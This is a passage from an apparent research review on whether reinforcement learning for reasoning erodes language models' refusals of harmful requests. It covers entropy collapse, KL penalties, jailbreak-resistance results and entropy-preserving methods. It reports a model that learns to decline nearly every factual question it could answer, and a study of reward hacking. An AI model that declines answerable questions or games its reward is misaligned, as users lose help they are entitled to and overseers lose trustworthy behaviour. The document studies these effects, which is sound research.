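In six of these tests, the distilled model declined to answer more than 75% of the questions. If the refusal share was similar on every question, the simplest version of sharpening would have made refusals even more common. Their consistent fall looks more like a shift towards answering. But these results concern moral judgments, not harmful requests.

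Some of the declined answers may also be formatting failures. The fine-tuned model s1.1-1.5B declined every short ethics question when the prompt included no examples and none when it included five. Such a complete change would be unlikely if the model were refusing because of the questions' content. But DeepScaleR declined more often with examples than without, so this explanation may not apply to it.

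### Drift from the reference model

Kini and colleagues suggest that behaviour changes because training moves a model away from its original distribution of responses. To measure this drift, they sampled responses from each reasoning model and compared the probability of each response under that model and under its instruct baseline. They averaged the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities to get the KL divergence.

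Unlike the usual KL penalty, this measurement uses the prompts on which behaviour might change. For models compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the results on ordinary ethics and post-cutoff news questions were:

| Model | KL, news questions | Change in news questions declined | KL, ethics questions | Change in short ethics questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.5 | −15.2 points | 19.3 | +46.4 points |
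| Distilled model | 12.3 | −15.7 points | 26.6 | +49.8 points |
| s1.1-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 294.3 | +28.3 points | 409.6 | +100.0 points |

Models that drifted further showed larger changes in refusal rate, but not always in the same direction. On the news questions, the model that drifted furthest declined to answer more often, while the other two declined less often. KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, but not whether it has moved towards refusal.

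Drift and entropy collapse are not fully separate explanations, because a model that becomes more certain also moves away from its reference model. If sharpening lowers a model's refusal share from 0.3 to 0.03, the KL divergence for the choice between refusing and complying is about 0.25 nats. The divergence is the same if sharpening raises the share from 0.7 to 0.97.

Most of the measured drift may have nothing to do with refusal. The divergence for a complete response is summed over all its tokens, and reasoning models often write hundreds of tokens before answering. Kini and colleagues show that a change in this reasoning alone can produce a large divergence, even if the model still gives the same answer when given the same reasoning. We therefore can't infer from the total divergence how much refusals changed.

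Kini and colleagues call their KL analysis "diagnostic rather than causal". It covers only some of their models and prompts, and they did not vary drift while holding the rest of training constant. The reinforcement learning measurement has the same problem as the refusal comparison, because the distance from the instruct model to DeepScaleR probably reflects distillation as well as reinforcement learning.

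### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Research on forgetting gives a reason to expect refusals to survive. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

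Scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly constant as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance, but only with substantial losses elsewhere. The contrast was greatest in mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, so one poorly chosen learning rate does not explain the result.

They found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task. Quadratic curves based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

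They explain the difference between the training methods by where the training responses come from. Reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, so it mostly adjusts the probabilities of responses the model could already give. Supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards text it would almost never have written.

In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels that would require the smallest change from the original model, then used those labels for supervised training. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so staying close to the original model seems to matter more than using reinforcement learning.

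If the same relation holds for refusals, a run that changes responses to mathematics only slightly should preserve most refusals. This fits the finding that harmful responses increased less after reasoning RL than after supervised fine-tuning. But the six benchmarks do not measure refusal. They mainly test what a model can do when asked, and a model can become less likely to refuse even if it is still able to write a refusal.

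The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning usually stays closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does, but reinforcement learning does not necessarily change the model as little as possible. The smallest change would keep equally correct methods in their original proportions, but Zhou and Li found that many valid solutions disappeared during training without a KL penalty.

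### Forgetting measured with safety prompts

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, included safety in a similar comparison. They used GRPO on four instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each run, they trained a model on one of three tasks with checkable answers (instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle). They then tested it on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark, and two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

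Reinforcement learning improved the trained task without noticeable losses on the others, while supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. The main result is an average over the other tasks, so it could hide a change in safety. After training on Countdown, the average covers five other datasets. A 10-point drop on one safety dataset would lower it by only 2 points, and a gain in mathematics could offset that. A 30-point drop on both safety datasets would lower it by 12 points, which would be harder to miss.

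Chen and colleagues also address a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is often described as mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates on some high-reward responses instead of covering them all. It might therefore seem more likely than supervised fine-tuning to abandon old behaviour.

They tested this in a simulation where one bell curve represented old knowledge and another a new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old curve to learn the new task, and mode-seeking training caused slightly more forgetting. The model's overlap with the old curve fell by 0.70, compared with 0.64 under the method that represented supervised fine-tuning.

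In a model with two bell curves, mode-seeking training could move one towards the new task and leave the other almost unchanged. The supervised method moved some probability away from the old curve, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Mode-seeking training therefore does not necessarily remove old behaviour if the model can learn the new task separately.

The simulation is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning must erase less common modes. But it assumes an ideal policy that includes the old curve. Reasoning RL on mathematics has no corresponding target for refusals, so they persist only if the updates don't change them.

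### Does a KL penalty explain the differences?

The studies used different KL penalties, but the strength of the penalty does not clearly explain their results. This table compares the runs from safety-trained models and adds the probable comparison for DeepScaleR:

| Study | Starting model | KL penalty, β | Closest measure to refusal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on mathematics | 0.0001 | Harmful responses | +2.3 points |
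| *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on code | Not stated | Harmful responses | +0.6 points |
| *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on mathematics | 0.001 | Harmful responses | +4.0 points |
| Kini and colleagues | Probably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Not stated | Ethics questions declined | −3 to −11 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen instruct models | 0.05 or 0 | Average over other tasks, including two safety datasets | No noticeable drop with the penalty, and usually similar without it |
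| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | None; six general benchmarks | Nearly unchanged |

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, harmful responses increased more with the stronger of the two known penalties, but those runs also differed in model size. Chen and colleagues provide a better test because they ran GRPO with and without a penalty on the same models. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar either way, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

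This suggests that the penalty was not the main reason these models kept their other abilities. A KL penalty could still help with refusals, but these studies did not test that well because they applied their penalties only to responses to the training prompts.

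## Do entropy and refusal move together?

Searches of the literature found no training run that rewarded only correct answers and recorded both policy entropy and refusals of harmful prompts, so it is unknown whether entropy and refusal rates fall together in ordinary reasoning RL. The closest published experiments trained models on safety prompts, and refusals became more common as entropy fell. But the rewards in those experiments favoured refusal, so the effect of falling entropy can't be separated from the effect of the rewards.

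### Low entropy as the reward

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for low-entropy responses. They had found that when four instruct models faced jailbreak attacks, safe responses had lower average token entropy than harmful ones. They then trained each model with GRPO and a KL penalty on 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset. The reward was the negative of the response's average token entropy, and nobody labelled responses as safe or harmful.

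The last two columns show the share of attacks that each model resisted, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods.

| Model | Entropy, safe responses | Entropy, harmful responses | Resisted before training | Resisted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.477 | 1.161 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.668 | 1.158 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.911 | 1.413 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
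| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.651 | 1.016 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy fell steadily during training while resistance to attacks rose. The hypothesis predicts the opposite for rare refusals, but the reward explains the result. Suppose a group of eight responses from this model contains three refusals and five harmful answers, each with the average entropy for its type in the table. The average reward is −0.88, so before rescaling each refusal has an advantage of +0.23 and each harmful answer has an advantage of −0.14. Training makes refusal more likely, even though it is the minority response, because its wording is more predictable.

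Shen and colleagues also reversed the reward, so that training favoured high entropy. The share of attacks resisted fell from 84.3% to 72.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 84.7% to 76.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Random rewards changed the share by less than one point, so the direction of the reward mattered, and further training on safety prompts was not enough to change refusals. The reversed reward also did general damage, lowering the Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 66.3% to 56.2%, which may explain some of the lost resistance.

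Some of the link between entropy and refusal on harmful prompts arises because safe responses have lower entropy than unsafe ones, so a larger share of them lowers the average. With the entropies in the table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average is 0.58 if 84.3% of its responses are safe and 0.48 if 99.1% are, even if the wording of each kind of response stays as varied as before. If the safe share fell to 50%, the average would rise to 0.82, which supports the earlier point that losing refusals can raise entropy.

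### A reward for safe answers

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) measured entropy and safety in the same models, but only before and after training. They trained three reasoning models with REINFORCE++ on safety prompts. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored each response. This reward favours safe answers, so training could sample refusals and reinforce them directly.

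They measured safety on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers an automatic judge scores from 0 to 1, and on AIR-Bench, where the score is the share of requests refused. For one model, they also measured entropy at "reflection words" such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", where a reasoning model often changes course. The table below omits the third model, Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, whose AttaQ scores also rose in most categories of harm.

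| Model | Training | AttaQ safety | AIR-Bench refusals | Entropy on AttaQ (bits) | Entropy on AIME 2024 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 3.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | not reported | not reported |
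| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | not reported | not reported |

After reinforcement learning, the distilled model's entropy on harmful prompts was 62% lower and its refusal rate was 40 points higher. On AIME problems, entropy fell by only 4%. The large entropy gap between harmful prompts and AIME problems existed before any safety training, so the safety reward did not create it.

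Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration, but their entropy figures only weakly support this. They measured the trained models' entropy on text that the original model wrote, including passages on harmful prompts that the trained models might no longer write themselves. The figures don't measure policy entropy in the usual sense, which is calculated from a model's own responses.

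Their link between entropy and reasoning is also doubtful. They connect the lower entropy on AIME after supervised fine-tuning with worse reasoning, but the fine-tuned model scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, slightly above the original model's 46.3%. Its score did fall on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they did not measure entropy there.

### Where one model family loses its variety

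Developers usually apply several kinds of training in sequence, so comparing the stages can show whether most variety disappears during reasoning RL. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage.

They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

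| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, reinforcement learning removed little diversity in any version, although the Think run used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Some individual losses were larger. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. But the RL-Zero result suggests that reasoning RL can leave responses to most kinds of prompt about as varied as before. Some of that variety consists of different mistakes, since the RL-Zero models solved only 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt.

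None of the 15 tasks consists of harmful prompts, so these results can't show what happened to refusals. They do lead to a prediction that Karouzos and colleagues do not make: if a loss of variety removed refusals, the Think version should lose most of its refusals in supervised fine-tuning and almost none in reinforcement learning. But developers commonly teach models to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, so variety would fall most at the stage where refusals increase. Researchers could check this by sampling responses to the same harmful prompts from each released checkpoint.

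The measure also differs from policy entropy. Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of word sequences often stayed level or increased while variety in meaning fell, so token entropy might not reflect the loss. On a creative writing task, the Think version's word-level score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### What each verdict pays

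When training samples two different responses, their relative rewards can matter more than which one was more common at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov show this in their logic task, where a model judges whether a statement follows from given facts and rules.

When a statement didn't follow, the model could wrongly claim that it did and receive a guaranteed reward of b. It could also give the correct verdict and list everything that did follow, receiving a reward of r if the list passed a check. One of their models produced a valid list 77% of the time, so its average reward for the correct verdict was 0.77r. As with abstention, training should favour the correct verdict only when its average reward is more than b.

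Before reinforcement learning, this model gave the correct verdict on 99% of such statements. When the reward for the correct verdict was 80% of the reward for the false one, both runs ended with at most 3% correct verdicts. Sharpening alone would have made the correct verdict even more common, so the higher reward for the false verdict must have overcome the model's initial tendency.

At 95%, the result was less predictable. In all four runs, correct verdicts first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. The model's success rate at writing valid lists had risen to about 0.87, which made the reward for the correct verdict 7% higher than for the false one.

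Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed this explanation by randomizing the reward. In four matching runs, they rewarded "correct" verdicts with 77% probability, whether or not the list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model could no longer raise it by improving, and "correct" verdicts disappeared in all four runs.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested abstention in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which initially solved 70.1% of the GSM8K training problems it attempted. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer, abstaining initially earns more reward on average than answering if the penalty is above about 2.3. Judging by the published payoff ratios, the model kept answering in one run with a penalty of about 3, but in two runs with a penalty of about 9 it ended up saying "I don't know" to almost every problem.

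Training on mathematics rewards neither refusing nor answering a harmful request, so no such threshold applies there. These experiments matter for the hypothesis because they show that a verdict can disappear, or recover after becoming the minority, for reasons unrelated to average token entropy.

### When declining takes over

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the model learned to decline almost every time. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same kind of reward on a mixture of short factual questions, some that it usually got right and some that it usually got wrong. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, which committed it to answering or declining, so they could read the exact probability of answering.

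In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still answer correctly 94% to 97% of the time when Che and colleagues forced it to answer.

The model's uncertainty over whether to answer was close to zero both before and after training, even though the model went from nearly always answering to nearly always refusing. The entropy of this choice is the same at a refusal rate of 1% as at 99%, so low entropy doesn't show whether the model mostly answers or mostly refuses.

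In a control experiment, Che and colleagues repeated the runs without the reward updates from the harder questions, and the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. The penalties for wrong answers on hard questions had therefore taught the model to decline easy ones too. This is clear evidence that declining can spread between prompts, although all the prompts were factual questions with the same two opening tokens.

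A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, and the mathematics explains why. If h is the probability of answering and v its log-odds, the pull of the penalty on v is proportional to:

h(1 − h)(v − v₀)

Here, v₀ is the log-odds in the reference model. The factor h(1 − h), which also appears in the formula for the push from a group of rollouts, shrinks much faster than the distance v − v₀ grows. Suppose the reference model answers with probability 0.999:

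| Probability of answering now | h(1 − h) | Size of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |

The penalty is weakest where the model has moved furthest. The reward's push is weak there for the same reason, so neither can easily bring the model back. Likewise, neither could easily restore refusal in a model that had almost stopped refusing, even if developers computed the penalty on harmful prompts.

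The probability of answering can still recover after it collapses. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, it collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, to a median of 1.0 and an average of 0.65. Tests at steps 1,000 and 8,000 would therefore have supported opposite conclusions about the training's effect. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text, where a model has no fixed point at which it chooses between answering and refusing.

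### Why two falling curves prove little

Even if someone published a reasoning RL run in which entropy and refusals both fell, this would be weak evidence that one caused the other. As with entropy and accuracy, two quantities that both change quickly at first and slowly later will be strongly correlated whatever the cause. The figures below are invented:

| Checkpoint | Entropy (nats) | Refusal rate | Response length (tokens) |
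|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 400 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 56% | 600 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 53% | 720 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 51% | 800 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 50% | 840 |

Refusal correlates with entropy at 0.99 and with response length at −0.998, so the data support length as a cause at least as well as they support entropy.

Response length could affect both entropy and refusal. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* notes that the average token entropy logged during training mixes reasoning with formatting and also depends on response length. Suppose a response contains 10 tokens where the model makes a real choice, with 1.5 nats each, and 90 routine tokens with 0.2 nats each. The average is 0.33 nats. If the response grows by 900 routine tokens, the average falls to 0.21, although the model is no more certain about any of the ten choices.

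Turning on a model's thinking block, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can change its safety without any training. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's safety score on AttaQ's questions about deception was 0.90 without thinking and 0.71 with it. If reasoning RL lengthens or alters this block, that change could reduce refusals even if the fall in entropy that occurs alongside it has no effect on them.

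Distance from the reference model might also explain changes in refusal, since it too grows during training, and models that drifted further tended to show larger changes in how often they refused. Its effect is hard to separate from that of entropy by comparing different models. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), entropy fell in all three models trained on GSM8K. The one that kept the highest entropy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, also had the longest responses and the smallest distance from its reference model. If that model had kept more refusals than the others, the cause might have been its entropy, its response length or its distance from the reference model.

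Training can also break a model in a way that looks like safety. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task that the model could almost never solve. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the model ended up repeating the same four-token output. The guide calls this output "safe" because it avoided risk on the task, not because the model refused anything. If a model collapsed in the same way on harmful prompts, a test that counts harmful responses would record an improvement.

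The way refusals are counted can create an apparent trend. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that software that searches for stock phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style. If training changes "I cannot help with that" into a less familiar refusal, the measured rate falls even though the model still refuses. The study used a language model as the judge in its own tests, which included 350 harmless prompts to detect unnecessary refusals.

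### How many responses a test would need

Rare refusals are expensive to measure. To detect a change in refusal share from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent responses needed at each checkpoint is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 5% to 2.5%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0244 = 0.0719 and the squared difference is 0.000625, so the formula gives about 900 responses.

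| Fall in refusal share | Responses needed per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 |
| 5% to 0.3% | 180 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 |
| 95% to 92.5% | 1,470 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 |

The second row shows the fall in refusals that sharpening would cause if it squared the probabilities of refusing and complying. Detecting a collapse that strong would take fairly few responses. Detecting a halving of rare refusals takes five times as many, and following it over 20 checkpoints would take 18,000.

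The formula assumes that responses are independent. Repeated responses to one prompt meet this assumption if the question is only about that prompt. Conclusions about harmful prompts in general require many prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. If researchers sample nine responses to each of 100 prompts, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the 900 responses give about as much precision as 180 independent ones. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint recovers some of the lost precision when comparing checkpoints, because differences between prompts largely cancel out.

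Testing for sharpening also requires separating prompts that the model rarely refuses from those it usually refuses, which can introduce a bias. If the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, there is an 11% chance that ten responses will include no refusals. If researchers use those ten responses both to classify the prompt as rarely refused and as the starting measurement, the refusal rate will appear to rise at the next checkpoint even if the model hasn't changed. They can avoid this by classifying prompts with one set of responses and taking the starting measurement from another.

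## Do methods that preserve entropy preserve refusal?

It is unknown whether entropy-preserving methods preserve refusals, because the main comparisons test mathematics, coding, tool use and similar tasks, not harmful requests. The available results give some reason to doubt that they do, because although the methods usually widen the range of mathematics problems a model can solve, they don't reliably preserve what it could do before on other kinds of prompt.

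### Rewarding uncertainty

The most direct method is an entropy bonus, which adds policy entropy to the training objective:

objective = expected reward + α H

Here, H is the average token entropy of the model's responses to training prompts, and α sets the size of the bonus. A fixed α is hard to choose, so some developers adjust α during training. The adaptive version in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target. The size of the bonus grows by a fixed amount after each step below the target and shrinks by the same amount after each step above it.

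Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, change the advantages instead. Their method, REPO, replaces each token's advantage with:

adjusted advantage = A(a) − c [ln π(a) + H]

The bracket is positive for tokens with likelihood above exp(−H) and negative for tokens below it. A positive c therefore makes training favour unlikely tokens more than it otherwise would. Petrenko and colleagues prove that one version, REPO-D, is equivalent to an entropy bonus but needs less memory.

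The earlier three-token example shows what holding entropy steady can require. The tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only A is correct. Under natural policy gradient, a c of about 0.63 cancels the fall in entropy. The advantages change as follows:

| Token | Correct? | Ordinary advantage | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | +0.3 | +0.02 |
| B | No | −0.7 | −0.19 |
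| C | No | −0.7 | +0.25 |

Training now favours C, a wrong answer, because it is rare. An entropy bonus on a harmful prompt would likewise favour a rare response, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer.

Petrenko and colleagues mostly use another version, REPO-R, which avoids rewarding wrong answers. It multiplies positive advantages by 1 − ζ ln π(a) and negative advantages by 1 + ζ ln π(a), and prevents advantages from changing sign. With ζ = 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets 23% more reinforcement in a correct response and a 23% smaller penalty in a wrong one. A controller doubles or halves ζ to bring entropy back to its starting level, and can make ζ negative if entropy rises too far.

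### Changing which tokens count

Clip-Higher, part of a training method called DAPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a correct response can then reach 0.0128 in one round of updates instead of 0.012. If it reached the limit in ten successive rounds, its probability would be about 0.12 instead of 0.06.

ADAPO, also from Petrenko and colleagues, adjusts this limit during training. The limit starts at 0.28. ADAPO multiplies it by 1.05 whenever entropy is below its starting level and by 0.95 whenever entropy is above that level, and keeps the result between 0.2 and 0.32.

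Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on the small set of tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov blocks updates from some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. With both methods, the model trains on the rest of the response as usual.

Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which *Revisiting Entropy* proposes, multiplies the loss on tokens in correct responses by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the model learns only from its wrong responses, which tends to raise entropy. At λ = 1, training is ordinary GRPO. The paper tries three schedules:

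- The stage-based version keeps λ at 0 for the first half of training and raises it steadily to 1 in the second half.
- The epoch-wise version raises λ from 0 to 1 in equal steps, one for each pass through the data.
- The entropy-guided version lowers λ by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 nats and raises it by 0.05 otherwise.

### Entropy and accuracy

*Revisiting Entropy* compares most of these methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, and scores on IF-Eval (instruction following) and LiveCodeBench (coding).

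| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, at least once in 64 | IF-Eval, at least once in 64 | Coding, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 80.5% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 66.2% | 5.9% |
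| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
| Reweighting, stage-based | 0.330 | 44.9% | 72.0% | 60.9% | 4.9% |
| Reweighting, epoch-wise | 0.052 | 45.1% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 6.9% |
| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 66.1% | 6.9% |

All seven methods kept more entropy than ordinary GRPO, with similar accuracy on single attempts at mathematics problems. They also solved more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, which is consistent with the idea that higher entropy preserves rare solutions.

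The pattern reverses outside mathematics. Ordinary GRPO reduced the share of IF-Eval prompts on which the model ever succeeded, and none of the seven methods made this drop smaller. The smallest differences could easily be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, but the drop with the stage-based method was almost twice as large as with ordinary GRPO. Success on coding problems was also much lower with all seven methods than with ordinary GRPO, perhaps because a more uncertain model makes more stray errors in code.

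These scores are only indirect evidence about rare responses. But if entropy-preserving methods generally protected rare responses outside the training task, we would expect at least some of them to protect the range on IF-Eval.

Petrenko and colleagues report similar mixed results for Qwen3-32B. They trained it on AppWorld, where a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps, and separately on competition mathematics. Each score below is the average of three runs, and entropy changes are measured from the starting model to the best checkpoint.

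| Method | AppWorld tasks completed | Entropy change | AIME 2024 score | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 71% | +27% | not reported | not reported |
| REPO-R | 73% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| DAPO | 73% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 78% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| RLOO | 77% | −36% | 53% | +28% |

On AppWorld, the four entropy-preserving methods all did better than GRPO. But RLOO, which makes only one update per batch, did about as well as the best of them even though it lost a third of its entropy. On AIME, the methods whose entropy rose the most scored lowest. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 models were already heavily optimized for AIME, which would leave little to gain from exploration.

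Small software details can reverse a method's effect on entropy. A common training library rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes tokens hit the upper clipping limit too early. The rounding changes the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when Petrenko and colleagues removed it and switched to a more precise 16-bit number format, entropy rose rapidly during DAPO training of Qwen3-8B instead of collapsing. A study of refusals therefore needs to measure entropy in each run, because the method's name is not enough to predict it.

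Entropy may also affect how easily a model learns something new. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R learned it better. If the same is true of safety training, preserving entropy could make lost refusals easier to restore. However, the experiment did not measure how well the models kept their earlier behaviour.

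### Keeping the model close to its old behaviour

Other methods hold a model near its earlier behaviour. If they protect refusals, the reason may be that the model has changed less, whatever its entropy. A model can have higher entropy without being held closer to its earlier behaviour. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which trained models with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping but could rise without it. The paper explains that clipping limits how far each update can move the model, so the run with higher entropy also had more freedom to drift.

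#### A KL penalty

As noted earlier, a KL penalty directly limits drift only on the prompts where developers compute it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which reports rates of unsafe responses after GRPO, expresses this limit mathematically. For a small change u in the model's parameters, the KL divergence is approximately:

KL ≈ ½ uᵀF u

The matrix F describes how strongly parameter changes affect responses to the training prompts, so even large changes incur almost no penalty if they barely affect those responses.

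The paper also gives a bound that would protect refusals if the divergence covered the right prompts. For the share of unsafe responses, or equally for the refusal share:

change in share ≤ √(KL ÷ 2)

The divergence on harmful prompts would have to stay below 0.005 nats per response, or 0.00001 nats per token over a 500-token response, to guarantee that the refusal rate changes by no more than five percentage points. Above 2 nats per response, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Kini and colleagues measured 8.5 to 19.3 nats for DeepScaleR, though on other kinds of prompt.

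The guarantee may not cover a harmful request if its format changes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety*, the penalty applies to the prompt format used in training, but the unsafe rate that matters here is the one in plain chat. The small divergences recorded during training therefore don't limit how much that rate can change.

A KL penalty also doesn't always preserve variety on the training task. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added one with a strength of 0.001 to GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems at least once in 128 attempts than it did without the penalty. In theory, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so this result is further evidence that real training runs don't reach that optimum.

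Keeping a model close to its original behaviour helps only if that behaviour was better than what training would produce. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this for reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without properly doing the task. In one of its settings, training made hacking rarer. A KL penalty of 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it pulled the model back towards its original mix of correct and hacked responses. Developers usually want to keep a model's original refusal behaviour, so the case for a penalty is stronger for refusals, provided the penalty covers harmful prompts.

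#### General-domain data

Developers can also add problems from other subjects to the training set. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for models trained on only 32 problems in a subject such as medicine, physics or coding. Entropy collapse is worse with so little data. The paper's method, HEAL, adds 384 questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

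HEAL selects these questions by multiplying two scores. One is highest when the model answers a question correctly half the time. The other is the average entropy of the most uncertain fifth of tokens in its responses.

HEAL then records how entropy rises and falls over each response in the target subject, and gives the response an extra reward if this pattern is closer to one from the commonsense questions than to any other from the target subject. The extra reward is 1, the same as for a correct answer, so a wrong answer with the right entropy pattern earns as much as a correct answer without it.

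For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average score over the three subjects was:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 32 target problems only | 36.2% |
| With 384 randomly chosen commonsense questions | 37.3% |
| With random questions and the entropy reward | 39.9% |
| Full HEAL | 41.1% |

The added questions alone helped only a little, and the entropy reward accounted for more of the improvement. HEAL also outscored an entropy bonus, Clip-Higher and KL-Cov in all three subjects. HEAL combines outside data with a reward for certain entropy patterns, so we can't tell from its results which of the two would protect an older behaviour.

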